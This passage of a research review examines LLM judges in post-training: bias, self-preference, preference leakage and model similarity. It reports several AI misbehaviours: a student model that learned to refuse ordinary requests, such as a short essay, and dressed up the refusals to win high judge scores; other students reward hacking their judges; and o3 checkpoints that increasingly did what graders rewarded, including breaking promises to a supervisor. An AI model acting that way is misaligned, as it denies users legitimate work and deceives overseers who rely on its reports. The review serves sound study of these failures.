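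The fitted weights correlated at 0.61 on average between judges, while each judge's own weights were very stable across the two halves of the data. Google's Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and its older Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. A developer who replaces a judge with its successor from the same supplier may therefore change what the student learns to prioritize.

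The judges' consensus on attributes is weaker than it first appears. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute verdict only if it stayed the same when they reversed the order of the answers. With a single reading, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on winners (76.7%). Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. Judges that chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so some of their disagreement is about facts rather than priorities.

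Developers can easily change the weight a judge gives to each attribute. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts and fitted new weights to a set of reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on new examples rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With only 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than fine-tuning on all four judges they tried, though fine-tuning won on three of the four with the full data. A developer can therefore change a judge's priorities with few labels, but has to decide what the priorities should be. A rubric that only lists insight and specificity leaves the judge's own priorities in place.

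### Hidden traits can pass through scores

In the owl experiments, the student learned from numbers that its teacher had written. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the students wrote their own lists of invented words or numbers and learned only from a judge's scores for those lists. The students were a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. The judge was a copy of the student's own starting model that the researchers had given a favourite animal, either through an instruction or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log of the probability it gave to that list, not by a rubric.

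Training changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi paired each run with a second one. Both runs began with the same parameters and prompts, but their judges favoured different animals. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi measured how far the two students' preferences had moved apart.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 set-ups. They excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists. They established transfer in 17 set-ups at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which allows about one in twenty of the positive results to be a false alarm. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

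The effects were small. In the paper's example, the odds of naming an elephant rather than a tiger differed between the twin students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student were equally likely to name either animal, the other would name the elephant about 51.7% of the time. Kim and Choi also sampled the students' answers in twelve cells. The choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither shift is statistically convincing after correction for the number of tests.

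They explain the successes and failures with four stages. The first is emission: the trait has to affect the scores, so that a judge that favours elephants ranks some lists differently from one that favours tigers. This happened in nearly every cell. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or to numbers of a certain size. The second stage is absorption, in which rewarding those particular lists also happens to make the student favour elephants. To a first approximation, one training step moves the twins apart by

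$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d_i\,k_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $d_i$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $i$. The number $k_i$ depends on the student: it measures how closely making list $i$ more likely goes together with favouring elephants. Take two lists with $d$ values of 0.1 and -0.1, and $k$ values of 2 and -1 (invented numbers). The sum is $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so the student whose judge favours elephants moves towards elephants. With the two $k$ values exchanged, the sum is -0.3 and it moves towards tigers, even though the judges' scores are the same as before.

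The third stage, transfer, requires these small pushes to add up while the student's writing keeps changing. In the last stage, behaviour, the shift has to reach the exact form of the word the student would use in an answer. A change in the probability of "sloths" does not necessarily affect the probability of "Sloth".

To test the cause directly, Kim and Choi also trained both twins in two cells on the average of the two judges' scores. This removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed, which was a few per cent of its variation. The transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before.

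A judge from the other model family did not produce detectable transfer in any cell. Its favourite animal still affected its scores in 45 of 46 cells, but it favoured different lists, which did not reliably move the student in the judge's direction. Larger judges with 8 billion parameters had no detectable effect either, even when they came from the student's own family. The experiments could have missed an effect this small, but the pattern agrees with the earlier experiments on text, in which hidden transfer depended on a close match between the two models.

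In twelve further cells, Kim and Choi replaced animals with dispositions, using judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training they found transfer in six cells, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The students' implied choices moved by about one percentage point at most. Someone who tried to plant a disposition this way would have little control over the result, so the method seems more likely to cause accidents than to give anyone power over a model. Such an accident is most likely in a lab that grades a new model with a close relative.

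### Learning the judge's mistakes

Training with a judge can give a student traits that the judge's maker never valued and would want to remove. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the "gold-standard" judge, whose verdicts counted as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then used those judges to train students with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Because the gold-standard judge took no direct part in training the students, its scores could show whether the students had improved or had only learned to score well with the small judges.

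Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most students trained with the immediate kind eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose for a time and then collapsed, which researchers call reward hacking. A larger judge delayed it but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. When students were trained with reasoning judges, their scores rose from both their own judge and the gold-standard judge.

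But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama student had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to surround the refusal with text that led the judge to treat it as correct. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected. Changing the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The student beat the baseline model about 90% of the time in creative writing and placed above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen students did much worse there.

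The student learned to exploit an error shared by gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, rather than adopting either model's values. Both judges are supposed to reward helpful answers, but they gave high scores to unnecessary refusals, and the student became useless to anyone who wanted an essay. If a judge prefers warm answers and its student becomes warmer, the student has learned a preference that someone could defend. These two kinds of learning are harder to separate in practice, because both raise the score. A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness, and these two judges had the same one. A better check is to show people what the student writes and ask whether the judge's maker would stand by the score.

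A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how models trained with it will turn out. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet training with the first judge led to collapsing scores, while training with the second produced students that fooled both it and the gold-standard judge. The reasoning judges had this effect only if they had been trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning. They may have learned its weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a student that learned to exploit the small judge could also exploit the large one.

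In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they changed only the format of the verdict. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Students trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. But that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where accuracy was measured.

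The likely reason is how GRPO uses scores. True-or-false verdicts often give several answers the same total, and if every answer in a group ties, the training signal is zero. Ratings separate more of the answers, so the student learns from more of them, including some that the ratings put in the wrong order. Most of the gains were small. The final grades also came from gpt-oss-120b, the model that Liu and colleagues' student had fooled, so they are not conclusive evidence that the answers improved.

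### Learning to please whoever is grading

After enough reinforcement learning, a model may start working out what its grader rewards instead of relying on fixed habits that happen to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model might reward hack without representing a grader, for example by learning to skip difficult tests as a reflex. A reward-seeking model might behave impeccably as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

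Since the two motives usually lead to the same actions, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, according to which the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones. A second copy read the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. If $f$ is single quotation marks, the grader gap is

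$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leadership wants } f),$$

with the other party wanting the opposite in each case. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between two other parties, such as users and leadership. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests but small or uncertain on the other two.

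A second set of documents replaced quotation marks with honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
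| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents may have made both copies think more about honesty, so the gap between their rates is more informative than either rate alone. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result. One plainer example comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, in a prompt with a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and it answered 4.

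To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. The measurement usually identified the right party, but the responses of a version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. The average grader gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

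"Grader" here covers any automatic scoring, including plain software tests, so a model could learn to do what graders reward without another model ever judging it. The finding still matters to the choice of a judge, because if a student only does what it expects the current grader to reward, it will follow the judge's values only until it believes that someone else, or nobody, is grading. The maker of the original judge then has less lasting influence than whoever runs the next grader, or can convince the model that they do.

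### From small models to large ones

Most of the student models in these experiments were tiny by 2026 standards, and the finding most likely to hold for larger models is the value bias in reward models. Christian and colleagues found it in reward models with up to 27 billion parameters and traced it in chat models with up to 70 billion, where it tended to be stronger. Their figure of 100,000 preference pairs is less certain to hold because it comes from models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. A larger model might need more pairs, though a leading lab can also afford more.

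The results on hidden transfer through scores are the hardest to extend to large labs. Kim and Choi's tests with 8-billion-parameter judges made the judge larger but not the student, and the two models no longer matched. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a large lab used a copy of a large model to grade that same model.

Using a larger judge does not obviously prevent a student from exploiting it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the student was far weaker than the judges it exploited, and a stronger student should be better at finding weaknesses. Judges have improved since GPT-4.1, and a lab would quickly notice a model that refused to write essays, but it might miss one that had learned to sound slightly more certain than its evidence justified.

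The evidence for reward-seeking comes from o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025, so it doesn't have to be extrapolated from small models. But the version measured had no safety training, so it is unclear how much of the tendency remained in the version OpenAI released.

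## Whether judge models favour their own outputs

A judge model that rates its own kind of writing too highly can distort both the training of other models and the benchmarks developers use to compare them. Researchers have measured this self-preference since at least 2023, and their estimates have fallen a lot. Early studies counted some correct verdicts as bias, and later ones still counted some ordinary mistakes.

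### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied models that judged summaries of news articles. The models could often tell their own summaries from others, and the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own. This suggests that hiding who wrote each answer would not make a judge impartial.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

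$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i\Big).$$

"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" reports that GPT-4 favoured its own answers. The paper links this to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 4 if it gives every token 0.25. Models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not they had written it. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is usually very familiar to it, and it doesn't need to recognise the text as its own.

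If a judge model's bias depended on recognising its own answers, it would help only those answers, whereas a preference for familiar text would help every model that writes like the judge, including models trained to resemble it.

### When a judge is right to pick itself

How often a judge picks its own answers doesn't show whether it is biased unless we also know how often those answers are better. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If its answers are better on 70 of the questions, it may have made no mistakes. If they are better on only 50, it picked its own answer at least 20 times when that answer wasn't better.

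Even an accurate count of who deserved to win doesn't settle the matter. Here are three invented judges whose own answers are better on 70 of the 100 questions:

| Judge | Picks its own answer when it is better (70 questions) | Picks its own answer when it is worse (30 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| C | 68 | 12 | 80 |

Judge B makes 20 mistakes, but they cancel out in the total. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two kinds of mistake with the formula

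$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m),$$

where $a$ is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, $u$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $m$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is better. For judge B this gives $0.10 - 0.10 = 0$, and for judge C it gives $0.12 - 0.02 = 0.10$. The harmful part is the first term, the credit a judge gives itself without having earned it.

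Measuring how much a judge model favours its own outputs requires an independent way to determine which answer is better, and a way to tell a biased judge from one that is simply bad at the task.

### Finding out which answer is better

One approach is to compare a judge's verdicts with those of other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold judgment". They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gave those answers.

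Measured against the gold judgment, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judgment gave it 54.5%. A comparison with the Llama model's verdict on the same answers, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would suggest instead that Qwen slightly favoured itself. Small models did much worse. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

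The accuracy of the gold judgment depends on the three models behind it. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, the gold judgment and human annotators picked the same winner in only 74, even though they gave one model similar win rates of 66% and 63%. The gold judges could easily introduce an error of a few points, so the large gaps for small models are much better evidence than the differences of about two points for large ones.

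A second approach uses questions with checkable answers instead of relying on opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. They also picked their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

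Self-preference is more worrying when the judge's own answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own mathematics answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Stronger models generally made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. So a strong judge may be reliable on average but poor at catching its own errors.

### Bias or bad judgement?

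A model that can't solve a problem probably can't grade answers to it either. It may pick its own wrong answer because that answer looks right, and it might pick the same answer if someone else had written it.

To test this, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's answer was inferior and replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer, leaving the better answer in place. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge picked its own inferior answer than the substitute. If judge C in the table above picked the substitute 10 times out of 30, only two of its 12 unearned wins would count as self-preference.

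They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier examples stayed statistically significant. Poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 10.4% went beyond the control. (One sentence in the paper's abstract seems to attach the 89.6% to the results that survived. The conclusion, the summary for lay readers and the table of results all fit the reading given here.)

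The findings on news summaries held up especially poorly. In one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49.2% of being the better one, but it gave other models' inferior summaries about 18 points more, reversing its apparent preference for itself.

The results varied widely around this average, though. On mathematics, the excess for a small Llama model fell from 30.6% to below zero, while the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 54 points to 20. On a test of general knowledge, the excess for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 65 points to 23. Larger models give fewer wrong answers to test, so some of these figures come from only a few dozen questions, but the pattern agrees with the earlier finding that strong models favour their own answers even when those answers are wrong.

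The swap can also remove too much. If the substitute comes from a model that writes much like the judge, the control subtracts the judge's preference for that style along with its ordinary mistakes. This is fine for testing whether judges recognise their own outputs, but anyone predicting which models a judge will favour needs to include its preference for a shared style.

Some judges seem to mark down their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each of 20 models judged its own answer against the other in the pair, in both orders, and a win counted only if the verdict was the same both times. As a baseline, each model also judged pairs written by two other models.

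Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4% for a given answer by another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Models that were good at writing or recognising good answers were not always fair judges.

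Claude's apparent bias against its own answers depends on the judgment of GPT-5 and Gemini, which rated the answers equal. If those two models overrate the kind of answer Claude writes, Claude would seem biased against itself even if it were fair. This kind of measure can show that a judge differs from other judges, but not that it is neutral.

### Rubrics reduce the bias but don't remove it

A rubric breaks a verdict into narrow questions, which should leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

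On programming problems, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b's was 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. A high ratio doesn't require many mistakes. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the tests correctly, and a judge that wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20. Strong models also tend to fail only the hard tests, where any judge is more likely to make mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but was still large, between 7 and 15 wherever it had failures to measure.

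On a test of simple instructions, such as a ban on commas, nearly all the judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was significant for only two. Judges that checked criteria showed much less self-preference than judges that compared two answers directly, but did no better than judges that gave each answer an overall score.

The effect can be large enough to change a ranking on a realistic benchmark. HealthBench scores medical advice against rubrics written by people. After correcting for how lenient each judge was in general, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 rated itself more than 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, and a small Gemma model almost 11 points too high. The two Llama judges did not overrate themselves. The study measured these errors against a majority vote of five models from the same families as the judges, so the true bias may be larger.

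Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. The communication and referral criteria are also the closest to values, and a rubric leaves the most to the judge's discretion when scoring them.

### Relatives and similar models

Judges also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge was given its own answers, but some answers came from a smaller or larger model in the judge's family.

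Judges supported answers from their own model family more than the other three judges supported those same answers, by an average of 6.7 points across the four families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others, so both judges added 7.6 points for their own family. Comparing one judge's support for different families' answers is misleading because the answers differ in quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so on that measure the Qwen judge appears to favour its own family by 16 points (62.0% against an average of 46.0% for the other families), while the Yi judge appears fair (49.7% against 50.1%).

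The familiarity of the text explains a good part of this bias. Judges gave a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own model family, compared with 0.25 in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the family effect in their statistical model shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, and other evidence is mixed. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was associated with self-recognition and answer length, but much less with perplexity.

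A 6.7-point lift is bigger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval ranking, where the median gap was about one point. Changing the mix of model families from a balanced panel of judges altered 18.5% of the individual results. However, all four families were fairly old open-weight models, and they had a more basic reliability problem, reversing their verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

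A judge and a candidate can also be alike without coming from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity by how much two models' mistakes overlap, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Self-preference may therefore be the extreme case of a broader preference for similar models, with judges favouring their own answers most, then those of related models, then those of unrelated models that make similar mistakes.

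### Preference leakage

A student can come to resemble a judge because the judge, or one of its relatives, wrote the student's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. They distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
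- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues used the same models as teachers and judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. Two of the teachers then judged the two students trained on their answers against each other.

Write $w_{ii}$ for the win rate that teacher $i$ gives its own student, $w_{ij}$ for the win rate that the other teacher, $j$, gives the same student, and $\bar w_i$ for the average of the two. The preference leakage score is

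$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i} + \frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right).$$

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and its rival's student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. If the two teachers agree completely, it is zero. These are the averages over two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0:

| The two teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
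|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | -0.1% | 1.7% |

Scores of 20% or more are large for students trained on only 30,000 answers each. The leakage increased when a larger share of the training data came from the teacher and when the judge and teacher were more closely related. It was worst for the smallest students, perhaps because a small model picks up a teacher's format more easily than its reasoning. Among question types, leakage was highest on subjective questions.

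Judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so this bias doesn't seem to depend on self-recognition. It is much more consistent with a preference for familiar text.

The score in the last row of the table measures only disagreement between the two judges, so a low score doesn't show that they are fair. It would be close to zero whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were both fair to the two students or had such similar preferences that both favoured the same things.

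Leakage is also hard to avoid when a model such as GPT-4 has both supplied training data for other models and graded popular benchmarks. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so people who run benchmarks often can't tell which models were trained on the judge's outputs.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

If judge models favour answers they recognise as their own, one remedy is to disguise who wrote them. Mahbub and Feng (2026) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed most of the differences in style between the two answers.

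They conclude that a judge can recognise its own work at several levels. Even after an answer is reworded, the judge might recognise the points it makes or the conclusion it reaches. Rewording also can't stop a judge from preferring the answer it considers correct.

Rewriting helped more in *Beyond the Surface*, but it didn't solve the problem either. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, and the amount by which an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model overrated itself fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This method adds another reference model, DeepSeek-V3, whose prose the judge then evaluates.

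Fine-tuning two models on the same chat dataset also reduced their self-preference, from 10.5 points to 2.1 for a Llama model and from 2.1 to 1.1 for a Qwen model. A judge has less reason to favour its own answer when the other answer is nearly the same. If every model in the industry had learned from one teacher, this measure would therefore show very little self-preference.

### Making the judge think harder

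Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to defend their wrong answers if they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. Later studies have been less encouraging. Roytburg and colleagues, using the swap as a control, found that reasoning helped some judges but made Qwen models worse. Yang and colleagues also saw bias rise slightly in some cases, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning effort on simple instructions. Reasoning probably helps most when a judge can catch its mistake by working through the problem again, but it can't do much about a preference that isn't a mistake in reasoning.

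Yang and colleagues had more success by having the judge compare two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won the most comparisons was the winner. This was meant to stop one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, from influencing the whole verdict. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four models they used this method on, and the models remained just as able to spot clearly better answers. But self-preference fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average for the other three was much lower. Someone also has to choose the five qualities and decide that they count equally.

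### Averaging over many judges

Combining judges is the most popular remedy. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families, accuracy stayed the same or rose, and self-preference fell but did not disappear. Most of the gain came from using accurate judges, and less from using different families. They could also reduce the bias by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. That is sensible for a programming test, but for medical advice or politics it may mean dropping the criteria on which the choice of judge matters most.

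Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, developed a way to correct each judge using the others. It builds on Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After each comparison, model $i$'s rating changes by

$$K\,(r - \hat p),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat p$ is the probability of winning implied by the current ratings, and $K$ sets how much one result counts. With $K=32$ and two equally rated models, a win is worth 16 points. In *UDA*, a small neural network sets a new $K$ for each comparison and replaces the win or loss with something in between. It looks at how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself would have written. If it set $K$ to 8 and $r$ to 0.7 for a suspicious win (invented values), the win would be worth only 1.6 points.

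The network's training target is the average rating from all the judges, not human labels, so it learns corrections that bring each judge closer to the group. The experiment used ten judges. Before correction, GLM-4-Flash overrated itself by 90% on one benchmark compared with the other judges, while GPT-4o underrated itself by 38%.

On 100 new prompts with human rankings, correction reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with the human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The plain average of the ten uncorrected judges had a higher correlation, 0.89, so the method is useful mainly to someone who wants to run a single judge afterwards rather than average all ten.

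Agreement between the judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the network without information on how similar each answer was to the judge's own. The judges then agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with the human rankings dropped to 0.51, well below its starting value. Someone without the human rankings would have seen only the closer agreement and might have chosen this version.

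### What similar judges can't correct

Like mixing teachers, averaging judges reduces only the biases that they don't all share. Zhang and colleagues give a simplified argument for their method, in which each judge's bias $\epsilon_k$ moves part of the way towards the group's average bias $\bar\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon_k' = \alpha\,\epsilon_k + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\epsilon.$$

If one judge overrates an answer by 10 points and another underrates it by 10, the average bias is zero and both judges improve. If all of them overrate it by 5 points, the average bias is 5 and each judge's bias stays the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as favouring long answers.

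Judge models sometimes share weaknesses. A panel of gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, would have unanimously approved of the student model that learned to refuse ordinary requests. A panel drawn from several companies may not be much more independent if its members learned from the same teacher models.

The correlation of 0.89 with human rankings suggests that shared biases had little effect in that test. But it measures only how well the judges ranked ten models against one another. If all ten hedged too much, or all took the same side on a contested question, the ranking could be perfect without revealing the fault. Detecting it would require human reviewers or a judge with different habits.

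## Measuring how alike models from different labs are

If developers train many models to resemble the same few reference models, models from different labs should also resemble one another. Researchers have found several kinds of resemblance, but shared reference models aren't the only possible cause, because the labs also collect much of the same web text and want to build similar assistants. Style, mistakes and opinions need separate tests, since two models can write alike and still disagree about politics.

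### Answers to open-ended questions

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They searched real chatbot conversations for requests with no single right answer, collected about 26,000, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. They analysed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

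To compare answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8.

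In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.81, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

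*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, the team measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm sorted the ideas.

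In one of the original tests, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, which is about two to three times as often. So some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested. The 61.2% also comes from answers by a single model. Pairs of different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range is almost the same as the scores for different-idea pairs. These scores are therefore better evidence that models repeat themselves than that labs' models copy one another.

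Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, the number would be one. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random from all 1,250 would include about 22 models. Eight is closer to distinct styles than to complete mixing, but here too, nobody knows what number 25 independent human writers would produce.

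The metaphor results are more convincing because they don't depend on a similarity threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river. In the original study's data, from 43 open-weight models, the figure was 90.2%. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of that data, so the answers are better described as one dominant image and many rare ones than as the two clusters, rivers and weavers, that Jiang and colleagues described.

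Responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so they exaggerate the general pattern. People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of human writers might use the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Neither study has a human baseline to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

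Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, include a human baseline, though for a different task. They compared which sentences people and models picked out of a text. Across 18 model set-ups from 11 companies, the median agreement between two models was 2.3 times the agreement between two readers. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did, and agreement rose with capability. This suggests that strong models have unusually similar tastes, but choosing sentences leaves far less room for variety than writing them.

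A developer or user can restore some variety by changing the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and most users will never write such a prompt.

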